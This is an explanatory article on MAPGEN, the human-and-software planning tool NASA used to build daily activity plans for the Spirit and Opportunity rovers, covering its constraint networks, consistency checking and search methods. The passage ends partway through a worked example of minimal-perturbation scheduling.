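# MAPGEN and mixed-initiative activity planning for NASA's Mars rovers

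## What did planning a rover's day involve, and why was planning software brought in?

MAPGEN, short for Mixed-initiative Activity Plan GenerATOR, was a computer program that NASA staff used from 2004 to plan the daily activities of Spirit and Opportunity, the two Mars Exploration Rovers. NASA's Ames Research Center in Moffett Field, California, built it with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena. Ames supplied the automated planning, and JPL ran the mission. MAPGEN ran on Earth, where a person and the program worked on the same plan. Other engineers then turned that plan into commands for the rover.

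### The rovers and their limits

Spirit landed in Gusev Crater on January 3, 2004, and Opportunity landed at Meridiani Planum, on the opposite side of the planet, on January 24. They were sent to explore the geology of Mars and especially to look for evidence of past water. Each rover had panoramic cameras, navigation cameras and a thermal emission spectrometer on a mast, and hazard cameras front and rear. A robotic arm carried a microscopic imager, two more spectrometers and a tool for grinding into rock at its end.

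Solar panels and a storage battery powered all of this, including the onboard computer, which drew so much power that planners had to ration the hours it was on. The rovers had enough sun to drive only in a four-hour window around noon, according to NASA Ames' *Intelligence Report* from the winter of the landings. They could also send only limited data. Sending it straight to Earth took a lot of energy, so they mostly relayed it through satellites orbiting Mars. Barrett, Bass and colleagues (2009), in *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations*, reported that these relay opportunities lasted about fifteen minutes each and came four times a sol (a Martian day of 24 hours, 39 minutes and 35 seconds). A signal took between 6 and 44 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so the team could not steer the rovers by joystick and had to send a whole sol's instructions at once.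 A rover that could not carry them out shut down until the next batch arrived, usually a sol later.

Engineers expected each rover to last about 90 sols (Martian days) before dust covered its solar panels. Gusts of wind kept blowing the dust off, and both rovers were still exploring five years later, but nobody could count on that in 2004. Each rover cost $400 million, so NASA Ames estimated that a lost day would waste $4.4 million. The mission team therefore decided to send each rover a new plan every sol.

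### From one Martian afternoon to the next morning

Tactical planning is the short cycle that turns the latest data from a rover into its next set of commands. It began in the Martian afternoon, when the rover sent its data to Earth and went to sleep, and it had to finish in time for the rover's morning. This left 19.5 hours for work on the ground, according to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* (Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, 2005). Early in the mission, the process took about 18 hours over three shifts, according to *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication* (Parke and Mishkin, 2005), which left little slack.

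Parke and Mishkin described a typical day on the Spirit team. The first shift started at 15:00 Earth time and reviewed the new data to determine the rover's condition and surroundings. The second shift started at 18:00, and the first shift briefed it in person. From 19:00 to 21:00, most of both shifts, about 66 people, met to decide what the rover should do next, with scientists arguing for the observations they wanted.

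At that stage the scientists had only rough guidance on how much energy, time and data they could use. The mission therefore encouraged them to oversubscribe, or request more than would fit, rather than risk leaving the rover with unused power and daylight. Someone then had to cut the list under time pressure.

The Tactical Activity Planner (TAP), the person who produced the rover's activity plan in a given shift, did much of that work. An activity is a unit of rover work, such as taking a panorama or heating a camera, with a start, an end and parameters. The TAP combined the scientists' requests with what the engineers needed, such as a test of how a heater warmed up, and scheduled them all. Each large activity broke down into smaller ones, so a typical plan contained from the high hundreds to the low thousands of low-level activities.

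The plan also had to comply with the flight rules, the written rules for operating the spacecraft safely. For example, the arm may not move while the rover is driving. Each plan also had its own daily constraints, which set the timing between particular activities to preserve what the scientists intended. A NASA Ames page about the tool for entering these constraints gives the example of three images that the rover must take an hour apart to measure changes in the atmosphere. If the rover takes one at the wrong time, the set is useless to the scientists. A single plan often had more than 100 daily constraints, too many for anyone to keep in their head. Early in the mission, activity planning for one sol took up to four hours, according to Barrett and colleagues.

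The TAP then presented the plan at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticized it and, if all went well, accepted it with minor changes. Engineers used the approved plan to write and validate the command sequences, the low-level instructions that the rover executes. The third shift began with an hour-long handover in which both teams went through the validated plan again, which let people who had not worked on it overnight check it too. After a last approval, the team transmitted the commands. The rover woke up and carried them out, and new data arrived in the afternoon.

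All of this moved with the Martian clock, so somebody who started work at noon one day started at 12:39 the next and at 1:18 the day after. Mission managers chose this arrangement, which they called Mars time, after a study described in *Choosing Mars-Time* (Bass, Wales and Shalin, 2004). The study scored possible staffing schemes out of 1,000 points, with 400 for achieving the full mission return and 100 for the effect on morale. Mars time did better on commanding the rovers every sol and on leaving a margin for trouble, but worse on how long people could sustain it. One team member walked into a wall after a series of Mars-time shifts, and another reported falling asleep at a freeway on-ramp, though Bass and colleagues add that other jobs with long night shifts have similar accidents.

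They also argue that Mars time partly made up for slow tools, since the team could have worked on an Earth schedule if it had been able to turn data into commands in fewer hours. The team did switch to an Earth schedule after about Spirit's 85th sol. On this view, Mars time and the planning software were both ways to meet the same deadline.

### Planning by hand

Spacecraft teams had traditionally planned by hand, which was practical on most deep-space missions because they had weeks to prepare a set of commands. On the surface of Mars, however, the outcome of one sol's drive determines what is possible on the next. The nearest precedent was Sojourner, the small rover of the 1997 Pathfinder mission. *An Integrated Planning and Scheduling Prototype for Automated Mars Rover Command Generation* (Sherwood, Mishkin and colleagues, 2001) describes how scientists circled interesting rocks on an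 image and handed it to the rover engineers, who built a one-day sequence of commands manually. The engineers' software estimated some kinds of resource use and identified certain flight rule violations, but it could not repair a plan, so an engineer who found a violation had to edit the sequence.

APGEN, JPL's general-purpose plan editor and resource simulator, left the repairs to people as well. *MAPGEN Planner* (Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, 2003) explains that a user typically arranged the activities, asked APGEN to calculate resources and check the rules, changed the plan by hand if there were violations, and then presumably checked again. If the rover had to take a picture between 10:10 and 10:30, a planner could still put it at 11:00 in APGEN and would learn of the mistake only afterwards. Under this passive enforcement, the software only reports violations. Under active enforcement,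 it prevents them by changing the plan or blocking the edit, so a picture dragged toward 11:00 stops at 10:30.

Passive software is fine for a handful of activities, but with a thousand activities, a hundred daily constraints and a shared battery, fixing one problem can easily create another. Sherwood and colleagues considered daily manual planning unsustainable even for Sojourner's two months. They thought it was error-prone and tiring, with the less obvious drawback that time reserved for building and checking sequences left scientists less time to choose targets. They were presenting their own automated planner, ASPEN, so they had some reason to exaggerate the problems of manual planning. Still, the new mission had two rovers with far more instruments than Sojourner, and by Parke and Mishkin's count it already needed about 300 people for surface operations, compared with 178 for Pathfinder.

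### Why not a program that returns a finished plan?

With a traditional automated planner, the operator loads the goals and starting conditions, pushes a button and waits for a complete plan. MAPGEN's designers judged that approach unacceptable for the rovers and instead built a mixed-initiative planner, in which a person and a program both add to and change the same plan. The hope, according to the preface to the *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (2005), held at the automated planning conference ICAPS, is that the two together perform better than either would alone.

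Bresina and colleagues explain the decision partly by the approval meeting. TAPs had to understand the plan well enough to vouch for it and defend it to the people whose observations they had just moved or dropped. In early user tests, plans built entirely by the program proved too hard to analyze in the time available, and TAPs preferred to build a plan in small pieces that they could follow. Bresina and colleagues do not say how many people took part in these tests or what plans they saw, so the tests alone are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the mission itself, where TAPs rarely asked for a whole plan at once.

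The designers also saw no feasible way to write down everything that makes a plan good in a form the program could use. Scientists had preferences about when to make an observation and which combination of cuts would do the least harm when not everything fit. Other qualities belonged to the plan as a whole, such as whether its pattern of resource use over the day was acceptable, or how complicated it would be to turn into command sequences. An experienced planner can see these things in a plan without being able to state them as rules.

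Battery use is hard to model, as Sherwood and colleagues found with ASPEN. How much energy an activity draws from the battery depends on temperature, current and voltage, and on how much solar power the other activities leave available at that moment. ASPEN treated resource use as constant for the length of an activity, so the calculation was wrong when two high-power activities overlapped, and the team had to devise a new way of representing resources.

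These two reasons call for different remedies. A program that explained its choices better might help people follow an automatic plan, but supplying the missing preferences would require a richer language for expressing them. MAPGEN was weak both at explaining its choices and at representing preferences, and its developers later named these as its most obvious shortcomings.

So the TAP and MAPGEN divided the work. The TAP directed the construction of the plan and judged its quality. MAPGEN continuously enforced constraints in the background and built part or all of the plan when the TAP asked. Unlike some mixed-initiative systems, it did not prompt the user for help in the middle of planning.

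### How Ames and JPL came to build it

MAPGEN, which assisted human planners, relied for its reasoning on EUROPA, a constraint-based planning framework from Ames. An earlier version of EUROPA had flown in 1999 on the spacecraft Deep Space 1 as part of the Remote Agent, an experiment in which onboard software planned and carried out the spacecraft's activities without human supervision. Kanna Rajan, who led the MAPGEN project, had been a principal member of the Remote Agent team.

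*What I Learned from Commanding Spirit and Opportunity* (Rajan, 2004) says the rover mission chose MAPGEN in September 2001. Development took three years and $3.25 million from a NASA technology program, SpaceNews reported. One condition of MAPGEN's adoption was that it use APGEN as its front end. Bresina and colleagues don't explain this requirement, but the reasons were probably that JPL had used APGEN on a number of missions, its operations staff knew the screens, and APGEN could already calculate power and other resources by simulating a plan forward in time. However, APGEN could not represent constraints between two activities, so the developers had to keep separate databases in APGEN and EUROPA synchronized and write another program, the Constraint Editor, for entering the daily constraints.

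According to a 2004 profile of Rajan in the magazine siliconindia, the first version of MAPGEN covered only flight and mission rules, and the developers added a way to capture the scientists' intent after the scientists began paying closer attention to the commanding process. Development continued until August 2003, which left very little time for training. At the first timed rehearsal, in September, the team failed to produce a plan within the half hour allowed. Rajan attributed this partly to users who had no idea how to use the tool.

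The mission responded with training and a contest between manual and automated planning, in which MAPGEN took 30 minutes and the manual method took four hours. This was a single trial, reported in a profile of the project's leader that does not compare the quality of the two plans. At about the same time, Brian Chafin, a TAP and a member of the MAPGEN team, told NASA Ames that staff could schedule potentially conflicting observations much more quickly with MAPGEN.

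On January 15, 2004, twelve days after landing, Spirit executed the first surface plan the team built with MAPGEN. The announcement of Rajan's talk that autumn called MAPGEN the first AI-based system to command a vehicle on the surface of another planet. The word "command" overstates its role, because a TAP, an approval meeting and a shift of sequence writers came between the program and the rover.

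## How did MAPGEN represent a plan and know whether it was consistent?

MAPGEN kept two copies of every plan. APGEN's copy gave each activity one start time, such as 9:20, while EUROPA's copy held a range of permitted start times for each activity and the constraints that limited it. The TAP worked on APGEN's copy on screen, and EUROPA used its own copy to check whether all the activities could fit together.

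### Two databases for one plan

Bresina and colleagues describe APGEN's database as a list of activities at specific times. If a scientist wanted two measurements within ten minutes of each other, APGEN could put one at 10:00 and the other at 10:05, but it could not record the ten-minute requirement. If somebody then moved the first to 11:00, the second stayed at 10:05. APGEN could also expand a large activity into its smaller parts, but it always did so in the same way, regardless of what else was in the plan.

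APGEN's strength was simulation. Because every activity had a definite time, APGEN could step through the sol and calculate the rover's state at each moment, from simple yes-or-no states to complicated numerical ones. Engineers first had to write an adaptation for each mission, which defined the types of activity, the method for calculating each resource and the forbidden combinations of resource states.

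EUROPA stored the relations that APGEN lacked. If the two measurements had to be within ten minutes of each other, EUROPA stored that as a constraint and could calculate how a change to one affected the other.

A third component, the synchronizer, passed changes between the two databases. When the TAP moved an activity on the screen, the synchronizer sent the change to EUROPA, and when EUROPA adjusted other activities as a result, the synchronizer sent their new times to APGEN. EUROPA's ranges allowed many different schedules, but APGEN could show only one, so MAPGEN picked a schedule close to what the TAP had before.

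Users entered the daily constraints through the Constraint Editor, which read in a plan, let them add, change or delete constraints, and passed the new set back to MAPGEN. In *MAPGEN*, a demonstration paper from after the landings, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a drive to a big rock that the rover must complete before 13:30 local Mars time. Developers could not have built this constraint into the software before launch because they did not yet know about the rock.

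### From an activity to a set of variables

Bresina and colleagues show how EUROPA represented an activity with the example of a heater for the panoramic camera, which has to be on for 25 minutes from 8:00. One could write this as a single statement with its times filled in:

`holds(8:00, 8:25, pan_cam_htr(on, 0:25))`

EUROPA instead put a variable in each of these places, and separate constraints set the activity's start to 8:00, its end to 8:25, its state to "on" and its duration to 25 minutes.

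This description is longer, but it separates the values from the activity. To let the heater start at any time between 8:00 and 8:30, EUROPA only had to loosen the constraint on the start and calculate the end from the start and the duration. It could also link the end of the heating to the start of a picture before either had a fixed time.

EUROPA represented both the rover's states and its activities as holding over intervals, so it treated "the camera is warm" in the same way as "the rover is driving". A plan was a network of variables joined by constraints, and building a plan meant changing the network. Frank and Jónsson designed this approach for problems with time, resources and several simultaneous activities, and they set out the theory behind it in *Constraint-based Attribute and Interval Planning*.

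A plan in this form could be consistent but incomplete. Before the landings, Ai-Chang and colleagues gave the example of a rule that the camera must be on and warmed up before it takes a picture. A plan that included the picture but not the heating had no conflicting activities, yet it was incomplete until a person or the software added the heating.

### Three kinds of constraint

Bresina and colleagues divide the constraints on time into three categories. One category, model constraints, came from EUROPA's general description of the rover and applied to every plan. Some model constraints were definitions, like those that tied the times of smaller activities to the time of the larger activity they made up. Others came from flight rules or from how the rover worked, such as the requirement that the onboard computer be on during any drive.

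The daily constraints, entered for a single plan, could set a minimum separation, a maximum or both. For example, the scientists might ask for three images of the atmosphere with gaps of at least thirty minutes and at most six hours. These were hard limits, and a scientist who wanted the images as far apart as possible could not enter that as a preference.

Expedient constraints were those the planner added itself. For example, a flight rule forbids moving the arm during a drive, so an arm activity has to come either before the drive or after it. The kind of network that EUROPA could check quickly cannot represent an "either ... or" constraint. The planner therefore chose one of the two orders and added it as a constraint, such as requiring the drive to end before the arm starts to move. The flight rule favored neither order, and Bresina and colleagues call such decisions arbitrary.

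Each "either ... or" constraint multiplies the number of possibilities. Ten pairs of activities that may not overlap can be ordered in up to 1,024 ways, and twenty pairs in up to about a million. *Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991), the paper on which this part of EUROPA is based, gives the example of a commuter who travels either by car, in 30 to 40 minutes, or by bus, in at least 60. One way to handle such a problem is to split it into simpler ones, each with one of the alternatives already chosen. MAPGEN's planner did something similar as it searched, but it needed to find only one set of choices that worked.

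Once an expedient constraint was in the network, EUROPA enforced it like any other. It could therefore stop a TAP from moving the arm activity to the other side of the drive, even though no scientist or engineer had asked for that constraint.

### The simple temporal network

After the planner had chosen these orders, the remaining constraints on time formed a simple temporal network, a set of time points linked by minimum and maximum separations. A time point is the start or end of an activity, or a fixed moment such as 8:00. For two time points x and y, each constraint has the form

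a ≤ y − x ≤ b

where a is the minimum separation and b the maximum. Either limit can be missing. This is enough for a surprising amount of what planners need. Hunsberger (2023), in *Recent Advances in Temporal Networks*, lists earliest permitted starts, deadlines, durations and requirements that one thing come before another. Researchers have since developed networks that also handle uncertainty and alternatives, but the simple temporal network remains the most basic kind.

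The first step in checking the network is to split each constraint into two inequalities, y − x ≤ b and x − y ≤ −a, which both set an upper limit on the difference between two time points. A diagram called the distance graph then shows each time point as a dot and each inequality y − x ≤ w as an arrow from x to y with length w. Some lengths are negative, because a minimum separation of a becomes an upper limit of −a.

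The limits on consecutive arrows can be added. If y is at most 30 minutes after x, and z is at most 5 minutes after y, then z is at most 35 minutes after x. Any route through the graph therefore gives a limit on the time difference between its two ends, and the shortest route gives the tightest limit.

Now suppose a route returns to its starting point and its total length is −15. Adding the inequalities along it gives x − x ≤ −15, or 0 ≤ −15, which is impossible, so a network with such a negative cycle has no solution.

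Conversely, a network with no negative cycle always has at least one solution. Dechter and colleagues, who credit the result to earlier work, prove this by constructing one. They set each time point to its shortest distance from a fixed origin, such as 8:00. For any arrow from x to y with length w, the shortest route to y cannot be longer than the shortest route to x followed by that arrow, so y is at most w after x, as the inequality requires. Since this holds for every arrow, the schedule satisfies the whole network.

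### A heater and a camera

*Activity Planning for the Mars Exploration Rovers*, another 2005 paper by Bresina, Jónsson, Morris and Rajan, gives an example with a heater and a camera. The heating takes 30 minutes and must start between 8:00 and 8:30. The camera must start between 9:20 and 9:40, and at most five minutes after the heating ends. The printed numbers conflict, presumably by mistake, which makes them a convenient test of the method.

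The table counts time in minutes after 8:00 and assumes that the camera cannot start until the heating is over.

| Constraint | Upper limit | Lower limit, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Heating starts between 8:00 and 8:30 | heating start − 8:00 ≤ 30 | 8:00 − heating start ≤ 0 |
| Heating lasts 30 minutes | heating end − heating start ≤ 30 | heating start − heating end ≤ −30 |
| Camera starts 0 to 5 minutes after heating ends | camera start − heating end ≤ 5 | heating end − camera start ≤ 0 |
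| Camera starts between 9:20 and 9:40 | camera start − 8:00 ≤ 100 | 8:00 − camera start ≤ −80 |

The arrows from 8:00 to the start of the heating (30), the end of the heating (30), the start of the camera (5) and back to 8:00 (−80) form a cycle. Its total is 30 + 30 + 5 − 80 = −15, which is negative, so no schedule can satisfy the constraints. In clock times, the heating must end by 9:00, so the camera must start by 9:05, but it may not start before 9:20.

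With four time points, the cycle is easy to find by eye. For a real plan, Bresina and colleagues refer to the Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes when some lengths are negative. It starts with the origin at zero and every other time point at infinity, then goes through all the inequalities repeatedly, lowering a time point's value whenever an inequality requires it. In the example, the start of the heating drops to 30, its end to 60 and the start of the camera to 65. The last inequality then lowers the origin from 0 to −15, as if 8:00 had to come no later than 7:45. Each further trip around the cycle would lower it by another 15 minutes, without end.

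In a network with n time points and no negative cycle, a shortest route never needs more than n − 1 arrows, so the algorithm's values settle within n − 1 rounds. If another round still lowers a value, the network has a negative cycle.

This was fast enough to use while somebody was working on a plan. A plan with 2,000 activities has about 4,000 time points, which are the activities' starts and ends. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm, one of the methods in a tutorial by Hunsberger (2004), computes the shortest distance between every pair of time points. The number of steps is proportional to the cube of the number of time points, in this case 64 billion. Bellman-Ford finds the distances from a single origin, and its worst case grows with the number of time points multiplied by the number of inequalities. With 20,000 inequalities, that would be 80 million steps.

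### Ranges instead of times

If the heating may start at any time from 8:00 to 9:10, the first upper limit in the table is 70 instead of 30, and the cycle that was negative adds up to 70 + 30 + 5 − 80 = 25. No negative cycle remains, so the plan is consistent.

The same graph gives the permitted range for each time point. The shortest distance from the origin to a time point is its latest possible time, and the shortest distance back to the origin, with the sign reversed, is its earliest. The shortest path from the start of the heating back to the origin (8:00) goes through the end of the heating and the start of the camera, and its length is 30 + 5 − 80 = −45. The heating therefore cannot start before 8:45, although its own constraint allows 8:00, because the camera may not start before 9:20 and the heating must end no more than five minutes before the camera starts.

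The heating can now start between 8:45 and 9:10 and end between 9:15 and 9:40, and the camera can start between 9:20 and 9:40. Working out these consequences is called propagation. Nobody entered the 8:45 limit, but once EUROPA had derived it, MAPGEN could stop a TAP from dragging the heating any earlier.

A plan that keeps these ranges is called a flexible plan. Every time within a range belongs to at least one valid schedule, but times chosen independently from each range may not work together. If the heating starts at 9:10, it ends at 9:40 and the camera has to start then, although 9:20 is also within the camera's range. Building a schedule therefore means choosing a time for one activity, working out the new ranges for the rest, and repeating. If the camera starts at 9:30, the heating has to start between 8:55 and 9:00. Dechter and colleagues prove that this procedure never reaches a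 dead end, whatever the order of the choices, as long as each choice respects all the limits that follow from the earlier ones.

This guarantee meant that a TAP could move an activity anywhere within its range, even for reasons the program did not represent, and EUROPA could always find times for the other activities. But it covered only the constraints in the network, and it held only while the planner's expedient orderings stayed fixed.

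### When the constraints conflict

If the constraints conflict, the negative cycle contains a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, called a nogood. In the heater example, the nogood consists of the latest start for the heating, the length of the heating, the maximum wait before the camera starts and the earliest start for the camera. It is minimal because removing any one of the four would resolve the conflict.

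The length of the cycle also shows how much has to change. The sum is 15 minutes too low, so one could let the heating start 15 minutes later or last 15 minutes longer, allow a 20-minute wait after the heating, or let the camera start at 9:05. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer any of these changes. To choose, someone has to know whether the camera would cool down too much in 20 minutes, or whether the picture would be useless at 9:05.

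When a network contained several conflicts, the Constraint Editor showed the user the first one it found, and showed the next only after the user resolved it. TAPs found this useful for editing constraints, but much less useful for building a plan, where a single nogood could involve hundreds of constraints.

Nogoods grew so large partly because the TAP and the planner built the plan in pieces. When the TAP asked for another activity, the planner had already put many activities in order without accounting for the new one's constraints, which often conflicted with those orderings. Many of the orderings were between low-level activities that the TAP had not placed individually. The length of a large activity also depended on all of its parts, so if the length mattered to the conflict, the nogood included the constraints on every part. The chain of constraints in a nogood could run through much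 of the plan before it returned to its starting point.

Bresina and colleagues report that EUROPA could not propagate information in a plan with violations. Going around a negative cycle again always makes a route shorter, so there is no shortest distance from which to calculate a range. MAPGEN therefore kept the plan in EUROPA consistent at all times, even when a TAP would have preferred to work with a temporarily inconsistent one.

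### Why the battery did not fit

A simple temporal network can relate the end of one activity to the start of another, but it can't represent the energy in the battery this way. *Activity Planning for the Mars Exploration Rovers* explains that this energy depended on heat, the time of day and how much charge the battery already had. Everything the rover had done since it woke up could affect whether it had enough power for a picture at 14:00.

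The only way to check was to give every activity a definite time and simulate the sol, which APGEN did. But a flexible plan allows many schedules, and a simulation tests only one. In the heater example, starting the heating at 8:45 and starting it at 9:10 both satisfy the timing constraints, but the sun is higher and the rover may be warmer at 9:10. One schedule could therefore keep the battery above its minimum while another did not. If the TAP moved an activity within its permitted range, EUROPA could guarantee that the timing constraints still held, but APGEN had to recalculate the energy.

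EUROPA could handle a resource that only one activity may use at a time, such as the arm, by putting the activities that use it in order. Power and data storage are harder because many activities use up part of the same supply.

The developers hoped to automate this work too. Before the landings, Ai-Chang and colleagues described a method that would try possible changes to a plan, estimate the effect of each and keep those that helped. They expected it to be more complicated than ordinary schedule repair because the resource calculations were complex and the best change was sometimes to add an activity that freed up a resource. A relay session that clears data from the rover's memory is presumably an example. According to the 2005 paper, these attempts at automatic repair had limited success.

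MAPGEN therefore enforced timing constraints but mostly just reported energy problems. When APGEN showed that a plan would drain the battery too far, the TAP had to decide what to shorten, move or drop, much as planners had done before MAPGEN. But EUROPA now kept the timing constraints satisfied while the TAP made those changes.

### Who wrote the rules?

EUROPA checked each plan against a domain model, which formally described the rover's activities and states and the rules that connected them. If the model was wrong, a plan could pass the check and still break a flight rule.

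*Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) describes where this model came from. Mission staff maintained an activity dictionary, a document that listed what the rover could do. A planning expert then wrote a separate model for EUROPA by hand. This model was as efficient as possible for the planner, but it often didn't match the dictionary. Developers of other mission tools wrote their own models in a similar way, so those could be inconsistent as well.

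The expert could not have converted the dictionary into a model automatically, because the dictionary left out information that a planner needs. For example, it did not record which activities needed sole control of the arm, or that deploying the arm leaves it extended for the next activity. People who look up activities in a dictionary may find such facts too obvious to write down. Aghevli and colleagues, who later worked on generating the model from the dictionary for other missions, reported that nobody had thought to include these facts in advance.

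A mismatch could cause two problems. If EUROPA's model was too loose, EUROPA would accept a plan it should have rejected. APGEN had its own adaptation and could check some rules independently, and the mistake could also be caught at the approval meeting or when the command sequences were validated. If the model was too strict, EUROPA would block an acceptable plan. The later checks couldn't reveal this, since they examined only the plan that the TAP produced. The TAP would have to suspect that the limit was wrong, which is hard when the explanation is a list of several hundred constraints.

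Aghevli and colleagues do not say how often either problem occurred or whether the rovers lost observations as a result. They had a reason to emphasize the faults of this arrangement, because they were describing the system they were building to replace it. But several of them had helped build MAPGEN, so they were criticizing their own work and knew it well.

A later look at the rover model showed that it used only a few patterns to express nearly all the operating restrictions. Most of these patterns specified the resource an activity needed, the state it required or the state it left behind. The general planning language allowed more complex structures than the hand-written model used, and much of the difficulty had been in keeping the model up to date.

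## How did MAPGEN build a plan and adjust it when a person changed something?

EUROPA could quickly check whether a set of timing constraints was consistent, but the check did not determine which activities went into the plan or in what order. The TAP could make those choices by hand or leave some or all of them to MAPGEN's planner, the part of the program that searched for a plan. Requested activities that were not in the plan stayed in a holding area called the hopper, and the planner tried to move them into the plan.

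### One activity at a time

The planner took activities in order of priority. According to *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences* (Bresina, Khatib and McGann, 2006), the scientists used five priority levels, and one activity at a given level counted for more than any number at lower levels. A two-hour observation at the top level would therefore take precedence over a dozen short ones at the next level down. This is a crude way to describe what scientists want. As Smith (2012) points out in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, they also valued combinations of goals, which a priority attached to one activity cannot express.

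After choosing an activity, the planner expanded it into its sub-activities and added whatever else the rules required, such as time to warm up a camera. Some of the new sub-activities were not allowed to overlap with ones already in the plan. For each such pair, the planner chose which came first and added that order as an expedient constraint, and EUROPA worked out the new permitted times. If the constraints now conflicted, the planner tried the opposite order.

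Suppose the plan already contains a two-hour drive that may start between 10:00 and 12:00. The next request is for an hour of arm work that may start at 9:30 or later and must finish by 12:30. If the drive goes first, it ends at 12:00 at the earliest, so the arm work can't finish until 13:00, which is too late. The planner therefore puts the arm work first. The arm work can now start between 9:30 and 11:00, and the drive between 10:30 and 12:00.

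If the rover must also take a picture from its new position by 12:15, the drive has to start by 10:15, but the arm work keeps it from starting before 10:30. The planner has to backtrack, which means returning to an earlier decision and trying another option. The only relevant decision is the order of the arm work and the drive, and the opposite order has already failed. No plan can contain all three activities, so one must be left out.

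The order of two activities could also matter for reasons the timing constraints did not cover. Before the landings, Ai-Chang and colleagues wanted the planner to keep the camera mast's rotation small, because they expected the mechanism to have a limited life.

### Going back to the right decision

With three activities, it's easy to see which decision to revisit. In a real plan, the planner might have made dozens of unrelated decisions since it ordered the arm work and the drive. The simplest form of backtracking undoes the most recent decision and tries every alternative to it before going back further, so the planner could spend a long time rearranging afternoon pictures before it reached the decision that caused a conflict in the morning.

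Ginsberg's *Dynamic Backtracking* illustrates the problem with a map of the United States on which neighboring states must have different colors. Someone colors the states along the Mississippi, then some western states, ending with Arizona, and then all the eastern states. Returning to the West, they color New Mexico and Utah but have no color left for Nevada. Simple backtracking would try a new color for New York, which can't help, because the states along the Mississippi separate the two halves of the map. Backjumping, an improved method, returns directly to Arizona but erases everything colored after it, including the whole East.

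Dynamic backtracking changes Arizona's color and keeps the colors of the eastern states. It records a reason for each option it rules out, for example that Nevada cannot be red because Arizona is red. When it has ruled out every color for Nevada, it uses these reasons to identify the states that could be responsible. It then removes the color of whichever of those states it colored most recently and deletes only the reasons that depended on that color. The remaining reasons are still valid, and deleting the outdated ones keeps memory use manageable.

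Ginsberg proves that this method always finishes and is complete, meaning it finds a solution whenever one exists. MAPGEN used a variation that was not complete.

### Giving up on an activity

Proving that an activity can't fit may require ruling out every possible arrangement of the rest of the plan. If forty pairs of activities must not overlap, each pair can go in either order, and checking every combination at one per millisecond could take about 35 years. Propagation eliminates most combinations before the planner reaches them, but nobody could guarantee a TAP that it would eliminate enough in time.

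MAPGEN therefore limited how much effort it put into each activity. It counted each of the planner's backtracks against the top-level activity that people had requested, rather than the low-level part that had caused the trouble. A panorama might have dozens of parts, and if each part had its own limit, the planner could put dozens of times as much effort into the panorama. Dropping a single part would also help little if the remaining parts depended on it.

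The size of the allowance depended on the activity's priority, so the planner presumably tried harder to fit in the more important ones. When an activity exceeded its allowance, the planner removed its parts from the plan and returned it to the hopper. The TAP could ask for it again later, perhaps after making room. The planner could also remove a lower-priority activity to make room for a more important one. Ai-Chang and colleagues described an early form of this in 2003: when the search seemed to be backtracking without progress, it could drop a low-priority activity.

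The planner also had a global timeout, because a TAP could request many activities at once and a limit on each activity did not limit the whole request. If time ran out partway through an activity, with some of its parts in order and others still missing, a cleanup step removed the unfinished work so that the TAP got back a smaller plan that was still consistent.

Because the planner could give up before it found room for an activity, a rejection did not prove that there was no room. In the example of the drive, the arm work and the picture, the planner could quickly establish that all three would not fit. But in a plan with hundreds of ordering decisions, when an activity came back to the hopper, the TAP could not tell from that alone whether there was no room or the planner had failed to find it.

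Bresina and colleagues report that the planner scheduled close to the maximum possible number of science observations when it built a whole plan by itself. They do not explain how they determined that maximum, and the count does not show whether the observations were at good times. Still, the result suggests that the planner did not often reject activities that would have fit.

Even a complete search for a consistent plan would not have found the most valuable set of observations. Smith, who also worked at NASA Ames, wrote in 2012 that research on choosing among too many goals had mostly covered a simpler problem, in which each goal has a reward, each action has a cost, and the best plan has the highest total reward minus costs. A rover's actions instead use up limited energy and data storage, and there is no natural way to weigh a watt-hour against the value of a picture of a rock.

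### Planning without knowing what comes next

The planner ignored an activity's constraints until it started to add that activity to the plan. This avoided reserving time for activities that might never get into the plan, but it also meant that one decision could rule out the next request.

Suppose the scientists require activity A to come before B, and B before C. A and C are in the plan and may not overlap, while B is still in the hopper. Both of the scientists' constraints involve B, so the planner is not yet enforcing either of them and may put C before A.

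When the TAP asks for B, A has to end before B starts, B has to end before C starts, and C has to end before A starts. Together, these constraints would require A to start at least 60 minutes after its own start. The planner can resolve the conflict only by reversing the order of A and C, but it may already have arranged many other activities around that order. If B uses up its allowance before the planner reverses them, B returns to the hopper, even though there may have been plenty of room for all three activities.

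MAPGEN reduced this problem with a reference schedule, a list of preferred times that the planner tried to stay close to. According to *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences*, the program made the first reference schedule by solving an easier version of the planning problem. This version contained only the scientists' constraints, so the program did not have to choose between alternative orders. The result was a flexible plan, from which the program picked specific times as close as possible to the start times that the scientists had set.

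For example, if the scientists set A, B and C all to noon, the reference schedule might put them at 12:00, 12:20 and 12:40. When the planner later has to order A and C, it first tries placing A before C, because that keeps both closer to their reference times. B's constraints therefore influence the plan while B is still in the hopper, before the planner enforces them.

Scientists could use the same mechanism to express a general preference. Bresina and colleagues mention setting every start time to the time of peak solar power, which pulled the whole plan toward midday.

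But the reference schedule only guided the planner's choices. It did not account for the flight rules about which activities may not overlap, so it could put a drive and unrelated arm work at the same time. The planner still had to separate them, and the order it chose could conflict with a later request. The scientists had also requested more activities than would fit, so some had to be left out whatever the order.

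### Changing as little as possible

Bresina and colleagues observed that users expected a small addition to a plan to cause only small changes elsewhere, and disliked it when the whole plan changed. After the initial planning, MAPGEN therefore kept updating the reference schedule to match the current plan and tried to stay close to that schedule after every change. The developers called this approach minimal perturbation.

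MAPGEN chose the times that it showed on the screen as follows:

1. Take a time point, such as the start of an activity, and look up its reference time and its current permitted range.
2. If the reference time is within the range, use it. If it is too early, use the earliest permitted time. If it is too late, use the latest.
3. Work out how this choice narrows the ranges of the other time points.
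4. Repeat with the next time point until every one has a time.

Because the ranges accounted for the earlier choices, the reference schedule did not have to be consistent. If two reference times conflicted, the program used one and moved the other as far as the constraints required.

The developers published an example with two activities. T1 lasts 15 minutes, may start at any time from 15 to 25, and has a reference time of 20. T2 may start from 30 to 45, has a reference time of 30, and must come after T1. Each reference time is allowed on its own, but if T1 starts at 20, it ends at 35, so T2 cannot start at 30.

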